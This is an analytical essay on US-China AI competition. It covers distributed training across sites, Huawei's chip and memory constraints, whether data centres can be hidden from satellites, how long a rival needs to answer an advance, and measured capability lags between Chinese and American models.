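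In December 2025, China switched on the Future Network Test Facility, which links computing in 40 cities. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, reports the much bolder claim that the network achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure means little without the size of the model and the number of chips, since the 5-billion-parameter model above would need only a tiny fraction of the bandwidth of a frontier model.

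### Work that tolerates distance

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at solving problems. Many copies of the model write answers, a program or another model scores them, and a separate group of chips uses the scores to update the parameters. The copies don't have to exchange anything with each other. They send back text, which takes very little bandwidth, and occasionally receive new parameters. Producing artificial training data is easier still to spread across sites, because the model that writes the data can stay the same.

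*TensorHub* (2026) tested this arrangement with the training chips in one data centre and the answering chips in another. At first, every answering chip waited 7.8 seconds for each set of new parameters because they all fetched the same data over the slow link. When only one copy of the model fetched the parameters and passed them on locally, its two chips waited 2.5 seconds and the others hardly waited at all.

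Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a ten-gigawatt cluster to go to work of this kind, and it chose ordinary training as its example because it is the hardest case. It acknowledges that a new method that needs more communication could favour single sites again.

This makes the H20 more valuable to China than its rating in H100-equivalents would indicate, because writing answers is inference, which the H20 does well. The discounted estimate of China's stock, which left out the H20s, is therefore too low for a project that relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

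### Huawei's large linked systems

Some groups of chips still need very fast links, especially those that share individual calculations. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so more of them have to share the same work. Huawei links hundreds or thousands of chips closely enough to run one large model as a single machine. Its CloudMatrix 384 has 384 Ascend 910Cs and is equivalent to about 300 H100s, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is equivalent to about 180 with only 72 chips. According to ServerNews, Huawei says that more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD systems are in operation and that the newer Atlas 950 is in large-scale commercial use.

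This approach uses a lot of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta has the processing power of 769,000 H100s and that its computing equipment needs 636 megawatts. Matching that processing power would take a million Ascend 910Cs. By the figures in Teague and colleagues, an H100 draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network. If a 910C draws as much, the Chinese site would need roughly 1,500 megawatts, 2.4 times as much as Microsoft's. China may be able to supply that more easily than the United States could. Some of its high-voltage lines carry more than 10 gigawatts, while the highest-capacity American corridors carry 6 or 7.

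Using more chips also makes failures more frequent. The Atlanta site needs only about 300,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, so a million Huawei chips would fail more than three times as often even if each were as reliable. Copper cables between racks reach only about three metres, so a machine that fills many racks also needs optical connections, and Teague and colleagues call optical failures arguably the most severe reliability problem in large clusters.

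Linking chips does not produce more of them, either. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together have less than 4 percent of the processing power of the chips that Nvidia ships. Huawei's main obstacle is a shortage of memory chips.

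### What it costs to mix chips

A Chinese national pool would contain Nvidia and Huawei chips of several generations. If every chip received an equal share of each batch, an Nvidia H800 working alongside a Huawei Ascend 910B would be idle about two-thirds of the time, because the 910B has a third of the H800's processing power. A project can avoid most of this waste by giving each site one kind of chip and a share of the work in proportion to its processing power.

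Douillard and colleagues trained a small model on groups of chips that ran at different speeds. They used two kinds of Google's TPU accelerators, with the slowest groups running 18 percent behind the fastest, and then added further differences in speed. When every group waited for all the others, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. When none waited, useful work rose to 100 percent of the time, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for late groups kept the chips fully busy and raised the score to 37.0.

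Both kinds of TPU come from one company and run the same software. Nvidia and Huawei chips don't, so a Chinese project using both would also have to keep two versions of its training software working together. The experiment doesn't measure that extra work.

### The drawbacks of one huge site

Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the largest training runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Few places can supply that much power. In the United States, a request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid takes over 55 months, and utilities hesitate to build for a customer that might go bankrupt. Spreading the load over ten sites of a gigawatt each would avoid much of this difficulty.

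Epoch AI still expects companies to build single campuses for as long as they can. One campus has fewer links that can fail, needs only one set of permits and can run any training method, including ones not yet invented. A government facing a rival has further reasons to spread its chips across several sites, because the rival can watch a huge site from space and would have only one target to sabotage.

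The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how analysts recognise a data centre's large halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling fans in satellite images. Images taken over months also show how far construction has got. The chips inside aren't visible, so analysts estimate those from the cooling equipment, company statements and other evidence.

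*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can mostly find even quite small data centres that nobody tries to hide, down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 10 megawatts. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. The limit rests on one analysis, in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

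### Whether China could hide one

Judging by electricity use, Harithas's idea of hiding clusters at smelters, or in industrial parks near big hydroelectric dams, could work for a cluster like the one in Memphis when he wrote. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts, less than a tenth of what Bahrain's 1.6-gigawatt smelter uses. Smelters also draw power steadily around the clock, as data centres do, so electricity records wouldn't easily reveal the chips. But a cluster equal to a million H100s, if built from Ascend 910Cs, would need almost 2 gigawatts on the same assumption as before, more than the whole Bahrain smelter.

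Cooling is harder to disguise than electricity use. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) say satellites may struggle to tell data centres from other industrial buildings, but they name cooling as a possible clue. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out a hidden one. They estimate a rough upper limit by counting chips. Analysts can probably trace all but about a million of the world's 20 million chips to an owner, so no hidden cluster should be much larger than a million.

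Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide chips in sealed pods on the seabed. Seawater would cool the chips well, but with current designs nobody could repair them without raising the pod. They conclude that a state trying to hide a cluster would more likely put it underground or in an industrial building. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect inspectors to struggle with any well-hidden site whose operators keep secrets.

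China may not need a secret building. It has 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, and if those chips were as good as the Ascend 910C, the centres would together equal at least 400,000 H100s, four times the Memphis cluster of 2024. Outsiders can find buildings of that size, but they can't easily learn whose work is running inside. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as acknowledging that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not identify its users, and that is true even in the United States, where companies publish far more. If Beijing ordered the 52 centres to work for one developer, satellite images would not show the change.

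## How long a country needs to bring its resources to bear

Before ordering China's 52 large computing centres to pool their chips, officials would have to notice an American advance and decide to answer it. Engineers would then have to free the chips, work out how the American developer had made the advance, train a new model and put it to use.

Some of these stages can only follow one another. Nobody can decide to answer an advance before noticing it, or use a model before training it. But researchers can work out the method on a few thousand chips while others clear the rest. For a rival that answers with an equal model of its own, this gives:

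*Response time = noticing + deciding + the longer of (freeing chips, working out the method) + training + putting to use*

The shorter of the two parallel stages adds nothing to the total time. If researchers need four months to work out a method, a government saves no time by freeing the chips in one month instead of three. The formula is slightly simplified, because experiments also need chips and go faster with more of them.

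### Noticing the advance

Harithas thinks it could take Americans one to two years to learn of a major Chinese advance, but this is a guess. He reasons in the CSIS paper that China would hide a breakthrough until it had fully developed it, to avoid provoking the United States while still vulnerable. He gives no past case as evidence. So far most Chinese developers have published their best models, and Americans can test them on the day they appear. They could not do this with a secret military project.

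Chinese officials have an easier task as long as American companies announce their models. But Epoch AI points out that leading developers could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. A rival would then notice these models later and have fewer of their outputs to learn from.

A rival can also get a warning before the other side has made any advance. Mateusz, who wrote about AI arms races at the research group Convergence Analysis in spring 2025, finds it ironic that a commission advising the US Congress openly recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI, since the original project was secret. A rival government that takes such a proposal seriously can start responding before anything has been built.

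### Deciding to answer and freeing the chips

Nobody has measured how long a government takes to decide. In early 2025, Mateusz found that the Chinese Communist Party had taken no clear position on whether to pursue an AI that would give it dominance over other states, and that the Party seemed mostly interested in particular applications. A government with those priorities might notice an American model within hours and still leave the response to its companies, which compete with American developers without being ordered to.

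The stages that come next also depend on how the rival chooses to respond. Sabotaging the leader's project requires no training run, but it may not save time. Mateusz notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, took several years to prepare.

A rival that wants to build a model can usually free up chips from other uses. RAND observed in 2025 that even American companies had spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. But the chips are scattered, and Epoch AI described China's domestic chips in 2025 as often defective.

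After obtaining chips, a developer also has to get its software to run on them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a single training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A planner who had counted those Ascend chips as available would have lost the months spent on the attempt.

DeepSeek had more success running a finished model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes how DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to them before releasing it in April 2026, reportedly with Huawei's engineers again. So China can probably reassign Huawei chips to inference much faster than to training. That still helps a project indirectly, since every Ascend that takes over customers' requests can free an Nvidia chip for training.

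### Working out the method and training the model

The best evidence on speed comes from developers who copied an advance without knowing exactly how the original worked. A small team of academics with little public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI cites this case along with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem at length before answering. Several developers followed o1 with their own reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute.

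The measured response time depends on the starting date. Mateusz writes that DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025, appeared barely a few weeks after OpenAI's o1. That is true of the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. But OpenAI had shown a preview in September, and counted from then, the response took about four months.

Both figures cover working out the method and training together, so adding a training run on top would count it twice. They may also be too optimistic as a guide to the next advance:

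- DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model it was already developing. A rival without a suitable model would have had to train one first.
- Successful copies become famous, while failed attempts mostly disappear from view. An average of the known cases would therefore come out too short.
- AlphaFold 2 was small by the standards of today's language models, and a few academics could hardly repeat a frontier training run.

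Some developers may now need less time to bring their resources to bear, because once they know something is possible, they know where to put their effort. A Chinese AI leader quoted in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* says China's developers are experts at optimising within existing frameworks but lack the appetite for risk needed to define the next one. If he is right, they are better placed to respond to an American advance than to make one first.

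This stage takes almost no time when the leader publishes the model itself. Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 on their cloud services within hours of its release because DeepSeek had made the trained parameters available to download.

Epoch AI assumes three months for the training run alone, a round number rather than a measurement. Even a developer who understood a new method on the day of its release would need that long, and the leader would keep improving its models in the meantime. In practice, a follower also has a good deal to find out first. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy their American rivals' results. A follower also has to build the large sets of practice tasks that reinforcement learning needs.

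Extra chips shorten some of this work more than the rest. Twice as many chips can in principle halve the time a training run takes, and they let researchers run more experiments at the same time. Extra chips don't help much when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

Deploying a model can be the shortest stage, as shown by the launch of V4 on two large cloud services that already had customers and chips. An army or a power company would have to test a new model and connect it to its own equipment, though it can do some of this with an older model while the new one is being trained. A government that wants to run millions of copies also needs enough chips, and may have to wait for new ones.

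### Why new chips take much longer

A rival without enough chips has to make them. By Epoch AI's median estimate, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produced about 800,000 accelerators in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, about 4 percent of Nvidia's output for that year, which is equivalent to 23 million. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives almost the same ratio for a higher count of two million Huawei chips in 2026.

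Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The table breaks down Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 by the source of the memory. The last column is calculated from the total and Epoch AI's finding that an Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of an H100.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
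| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei designed the 950PR for the part of inference when a model reads a prompt, so it is poorly suited to training. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile used for the chips in the second row to run out in 2026. Only the third row covers chips with fast memory that China could keep making without smuggling. At the rate in that row, equipping a project with 300,000 H100-equivalents would take two and a half years.

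Even the third row may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it ships. Prices also point to a shortage. Chinese chipmakers raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent in two months, according to a Reuters report relayed in CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). An Ascend 910C that cost about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year now costs more than 110,000.

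CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, plans to make far more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. (A wafer is the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts chips.) Even so, Huawei would make only about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, it makes 12 to 18 million, which is still fewer than Nvidia makes in 2026.

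### From the factory to the finished chip

Slow chip production adds to the delay caused by the memory shortage. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, from the first step on the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures for Nvidia. If the Chinese government ordered more chips today, it would not receive the first of them until next summer.

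Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to get from memory wafer to finished accelerator and that CXMT reaches each year's planned capacity only in December. Together these assumptions cut its estimate of what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Most of the benefit of a factory's expansion in one year arrives in the next.

SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has little capacity to spare. Its factories ran at 97.3 percent of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. That figure covers all its products, from car parts to phone chips, so the state could still displace other customers to make room for AI. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that lasts until the middle or end of 2028, according to Ma (2026): *SMIC’s Q3 net profit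 more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*.

China is expanding its chip production and aims to raise output of the most advanced chips it can make from fewer than 20,000 wafers a month in February 2026 to 100,000 within one to two years, according to Nikkei's sources, cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). But SMIC warned early in 2026 that equipment it had already bought might not become full production capacity that year, Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand* reports.

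Useful output also depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. SMIC doesn't publish its yield for Huawei's processors, but Epoch AI shows why yield falls as chips get larger. If 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the same density of defects leaves only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre chips working. By the same formula, about 35 percent of the 400-square-millimetre pieces in an Ascend 950 would work, against 18 percent of the 665-square-millimetre pieces in the older 910C. Each accelerator uses two pieces, so switching to the smaller ones would give Huawei roughly three times as many accelerators per wafer.

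A rough estimate of processor output suggests that memory is the tighter limit. A standard wafer has room for about 140 of the smaller pieces. If 35 percent work, that is enough for some 25 accelerators, so 1.5 million accelerators take 60,000 wafers, or three months of production at 20,000 a month. The yield is an assumption and the same factories also make phone chips, but SMIC's accelerator output would have to be much lower than this before processors became scarcer than HBM.

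A country that needs better machines before it can make better chips has to wait even longer. CSIS relayed claims that Huawei was testing its own version of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and was aiming for volume production in 2027. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines of this kind to make a difference until after 2030.

Renting compute is quicker because the chips already exist. Based on figures in ServerNews, the Institute for Progress projects that additional foreign cloud compute will provide about two-fifths of China's compute growth in 2027, though the November rule could remove much of that foreign compute.

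### Buildings and electricity

A country can build a data centre while a factory makes the chips, so construction delays a response only if it takes longer than chipmaking, and it need not. xAI says it built its first cluster in Memphis in 122 days, though it started with an empty factory building. In spring 2025, Mateusz thought China could realistically open a data centre to compete with Stargate, OpenAI's huge American project, by late 2026, about a year and a half later.

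Electricity is the greater obstacle in the United States, where a large new connection to the grid takes more than 55 months. It is a smaller obstacle in China, where Huawei's whole output for 2026 would need roughly 2.3 gigawatts at the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier. That is little more than the planned capacity of Envision's campus in Ulanqab. Nvidia's newest chips use about 2.1 kilowatts each at Microsoft's Atlanta site. At that rate, the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 would need around 12.5 gigawatts worldwide, most of it presumably in the United States.

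China's advantage in electric power is therefore of limited use for now, because it can probably connect chips faster than it can make them. American companies have the opposite problem. If the United States had to expand quickly, it might have accelerators sitting in warehouses because it couldn't connect them to power.

### Two timelines

The two processes have very different response times. In the table, one rival reassigns chips it already has, while the other has to make the equivalent of 300,000 H100s. The durations are illustrative. Working out the method and training the model take seven months in total, the time the AlphaFold 2 team needed. Three of those months are for the training run, a figure taken from Epoch AI. The times for deciding, reassigning chips and deploying the model are invented.

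| Stage | Rival that reassigns chips | Rival that must make chips |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | At once | At once |
| Deciding | 1 month | 1 month |
| Getting the chips | 2 months | 20 months |
| Working out the method | 4 months, at the same time | 4 months, at the same time |
| Training | 3 months | 3 months |
| Putting to use | 1 month | 1 month |
| **Response time** | **9 months** | **25 months** |
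| If it notices 12 months late | 21 months | 37 months |
| If it notices 24 months late | 33 months | 49 months |

Making the chips takes 20 months, eight until the first are ready and twelve more until the last. An Ascend 950 has half the computing power of an H100, so the rival needs 600,000 of them, and the table is based on a supply of 50,000 a month. That supply is a generous assumption, since it is 40 percent of Huawei's estimated output in 2026 and two and a half times as many chips as Epoch AI thinks Huawei can equip with Chinese HBM. A rival that first had to expand its factories would need another one to two years, if it met the target Nikkei reports.

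The first rival's longest stage is working out the method. More chips would help somewhat, and better researchers or a well-placed spy might help more. The second rival spends four-fifths of its response time obtaining chips, and it has the method ready more than a year before it can use it.

The second rival could save time by starting to train when the first chips arrive. The run needs 300,000 H100-equivalents for three months, or 900,000 H100-equivalent-months. If 25,000 H100-equivalents arrive every month and all of them join the run immediately, the run finishes eight and a half months after the first delivery, and the response time falls from 25 months to 18 and a half. Google's researchers have trained a small model on chips that joined partway through without losing efficiency, but nobody has publicly done so with a frontier model.

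Late detection delays both rivals by the same number of months, but it does more harm to the one with the chips. A year's delay more than doubles that rival's response time, from 9 months to 21, and becomes by far the longest stage. It lengthens the other rival's response by about half. If CSIS's guess is right, a government that has the chips would gain more from better intelligence than from a bigger pool. Either rival may recover some of the lost time, because after a year or two the method may have leaked.

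The second rival can also make chips continuously, without waiting to notice an advance, so that it has a stock to reassign when it needs one. Chinese companies did something similar with memory in the last months of 2024, when they bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before American controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Huawei was still building accelerators with the stacks two years later.

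### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Mateusz cites this and the space race as the two clearest examples of a rival answering an American project. The Soviet bomb project resembles the second timeline. Soviet spies had reported on the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima, and the first Soviet bomb largely copied an American design, so noticing the project and working out a method did not take up most of the four years. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, and it had no existing stock to take from other users.

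The four years the Soviet Union took to match the American atomic bomb are a poor estimate for AI. China already has millions of accelerators that can switch from running shopping apps to training a model, whereas no civilian industry in 1945 used plutonium that could be diverted to a bomb. A copy of the 1945 bomb was also still a terrible weapon in 1949, while an AI model that equals the best of four years earlier would be far behind.

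The Soviet nuclear test was also easier to detect than AI training would be. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the test within days. Training a model releases nothing comparable into the air, so a secret AI project could stay hidden after it had succeeded.

### Whether a centralised state responds faster

China's government can redirect an industry. Nvidia had 66 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2024, by an estimate that Tom's Hardware cites, and its chief executive put its share at zero in the spring of 2026. American export controls caused much of this decline, but Beijing also told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent placed large orders with Huawei instead. Huawei now promises the Ascend 960DT, a training chip, for the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according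 to ServerNews.

The same instruction made China's short-term position worse. Washington had licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, a much better training chip than the 950PR, on condition that Chinese buyers used it inside China, but Beijing wanted Nvidia hardware used abroad. Chinese companies had ordered H200s, but none had been delivered by May 2026. The central decision took effect quickly, but it was the wrong one for a rival that urgently needed compute.

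Reorganising the state can also waste years. In 2018 China's Ministry of Science and Technology took over functions from 15 other state bodies, and the administrative work overwhelmed it. CSIS calls this a "classic centralization overreach". The government did not reverse the change until 2023, when it moved many of the ministry's tasks elsewhere and set up the party commission under Ding Xuexiang. Harithas gives no example of the commission acting faster than the ministry did.

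The American government has been slow as well. It took a year to close the first gaps in its chip controls of October 2022 and four years to restrict rented compute. But the quick responses described above, to AlphaFold 2 and o1, came from academics and companies that didn't wait for a government. A chief executive can move the company's own chips from serving customers to research without outside approval. A state has an advantage mainly when the chips belong to several companies that don't want to give them up.

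The value of that advantage depends on how long the companies would resist. If they held out for nine months in the first timeline, the response would take 14 months instead of 9. A government that could force them to hand over their chips in two months would save those five months. One that could do it in two weeks would save no more, because its researchers would still be working out the method.

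## How much lead a compute advantage has bought

Those response times are partly invented, but analysts can measure the lag between Chinese and American models because developers in both countries release models that outsiders can test. By most estimates, the United States has five to 16 times as much compute as China, depending on what is counted. Comparing that advantage with the lag gives a rough idea of how much of a time lead the extra compute has given the United States.

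### The measured lag

The longest record comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The index is based on item response theory, a statistical method also used to design exams. For each test, Epoch AI estimates how capable a model must be to score 50 percent and how steeply scores rise around that point. It then gives each model the capability score that best predicts all its results, so nobody has to weight the tests by hand.

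DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached that level on 31 March, which makes the lag eight months. The difference in points implies a shorter lag of 6.4 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released ten days after DeepSeek's model, scored 152.0, or 7.4 points more, and according to Epoch AI the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Both estimates are imprecise because the 90 percent range for DeepSeek's score is six points wide, which is equal to five months of progress.

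Governments are most interested in dangerous abilities such as hacking. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute both test models. NDTV reports that the British institute compared Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed frontier models. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes a joint U.S.-British assessment of Kimi K3.

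Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, however, described the AI gap between the US and China as "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that China's lag could grow to nine months.

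| Source and test | Chinese models | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | Best at each time | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| scaling01, capabilities index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| US and British governments, hacking, from CFR | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
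| AI Security Institute, hacking, from NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| The same | Leading open-weight models | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Stanford, user preferences, from Business Today | Best at the time | March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| Epoch AI, from Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the figures disagree

Three of the rows cover the same model in the same month, but the leads they give range from just over one month to six. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, gives 58 percent of the weight in its index to short programming problems and to tasks in which a model acts on its own, and Kimi K3 is very good at those. But it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Moonshot's own list of 35 tests included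 no serious mathematics, hacking or very long documents. scaling01 therefore accepts that Kimi K3 was close to the American frontier in programming, but not in general.

Stanford's 2.7 percent can't be converted into months. It comes from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The site turns their votes into ratings like those of chess players. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the American model's rating as 1,503 and the Chinese model's as 1,464. On a chess scale, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. The percentage difference between two such ratings is arbitrary because the scale could start anywhere.

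Voters can also prefer a model only 56 percent of the time even when it is much more capable. According to Epoch AI, voters chose OpenAI's GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5-mini about equally often, though the smaller model does quite a bit worse on some other tests. Most people's questions are probably too easy to tell the best models apart. Stanford's finding therefore shows that Chinese chatbots are nearly as pleasant to use as American ones, which matters commercially, but it is weak evidence of whether they could do the same research or find the same security flaws.

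The measured lead also depends on the date. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by September. In late November the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, although Artificial Analysis had changed its method by then. The lag grows by a month every month between Chinese releases, and analysts usually measure it on the day a new Chinese model appears, when it is shortest.

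Most of these figures are also measured from public release, and American developers often finish their best models well before that. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds its author's own estimate of two months to the American lead for this reason, and cites evidence that Chinese developers rush their models out.

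A lag can stay short while the gap in ability grows. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 but an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. If the leader makes a big jump, the gap in points widens at once, but the lag in time doesn't immediately grow.

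### Converting a compute ratio into months

In the Institute for Progress's calculation, as ChinaTalk describes it, the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months of that through distillation, which leaves them about 6.5 months behind.

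A simple formula connects the 16 and the 13. Suppose an American developer trains a model today, and a Chinese developer has a sixteenth of the compute. The Chinese developer can't match the model yet, but it gets more chips every year, and better methods reduce the compute needed for the same result. Multiplying the growth in chips by the growth in efficiency gives the growth in effective compute, *g* times a year. After *L* years the Chinese developer's effective compute has grown by a factor of *g* to the power *L*. It matches today's American model when that factor reaches 16, so:

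*Lead in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(g)*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A ratio of 16 and a lead of 13 months give a *g* of about 13, so effective compute grows about thirteenfold each year. At that rate, a lead of 6.5 months corresponds to a ratio of 4. Distillation would therefore help Chinese developers as much as quadrupling their compute.

Because the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, a large change in compute changes the lead only modestly. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings and corresponds to a 13-month lead, so each doubling adds 3.25 months. If China doubled the compute of its best project by pooling chips, its lag would eventually shrink by about three months. The United States would have to go from 16 to 64 times China's compute to add 6.5 months to its lead.

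The formula assumes that the ratio is constant and that the follower's methods are always as good as the leader's. Even the 13-month lead "without distillation" therefore assumes that the follower learns a lot from the leader. If Chinese methods were half a year behind American ones and methods became three times as efficient each year, the lead would be almost 16 months. In ChinaTalk's view, too, following closely behind the Americans is worth more than 6.5 months. Even without distillation, a follower can wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice tasks for far less.

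### Checking the growth rate

According to Heffernan, the institute used the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, the 13-month lead from a 16-fold compute advantage is about 15 points, or just under 4 points per doubling. This matches the formula if every doubling of compute adds the same number of points and the frontier keeps rising steadily. Models without step-by-step reasoning gained only 6 points a year. At that pace, a 15-point lead would have lasted two and a half years, so the same lead in ability lasts much less time when the whole field moves faster.

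It is plausible that effective compute grows thirteenfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates of how fast training methods become more efficient, all between about three and four times a year. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in effective compute of 12 to 16 times a year, at which a 16-fold advantage would be worth 12 to 13.4 months. If compute only triples each year, as the world total did in 2025, and efficiency also triples, the lead is 15 months.

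A much higher growth rate would explain the observed lag without a separate deduction for distillation. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests that the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability might fall by a factor of 60 each year once somebody has reached it. Combined with a factor of four for chips, that would make a 16-fold advantage worth only six months, which matches the observed lag. The discussion of that estimate includes objections that 60 is too high and that three is too low. Such estimates also compare finished models, some of which may have learned from stronger ones, so part of the apparent gain in efficiency may itself be distillation.

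### Inventing, copying and distilling

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up for the shortfall by using their compute better. A method narrows the gap only if it helps these developers more than it helps the leaders, since equal gains would leave the gap tenfold.

Having less compute probably doesn't make developers better at inventing new methods. Scarcity gives Chinese developers a strong reason to economise, and DeepSeek has invented important compute-saving techniques, such as multi-head latent attention. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and some inventions save more compute the larger the model is. Richer companies also pay researchers more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based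 language models, and OpenAI developed the first reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that rich developers are more likely to invent faster than poor ones.

Copying spares a follower many failed experiments, but the result may be worse than the original. The copy of AlphaFold 2 that academics made in seven months scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for the original. American companies copy too, and they can study Chinese methods closely because most Chinese developers publish their models. Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Economists have measured how much companies in general gain from each other's research. In one paper, a company's market value rose by 2 to 3 percent when firms with similar technology spent 10 percent more on research. That effect isn't directly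 comparable with the effect of compute, but it hardly seems large enough to cancel a tenfold gap.

Distillation favours the follower more clearly, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. It is also a normal technique. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the model. The dispute is about developers who distil a rival's model without permission.

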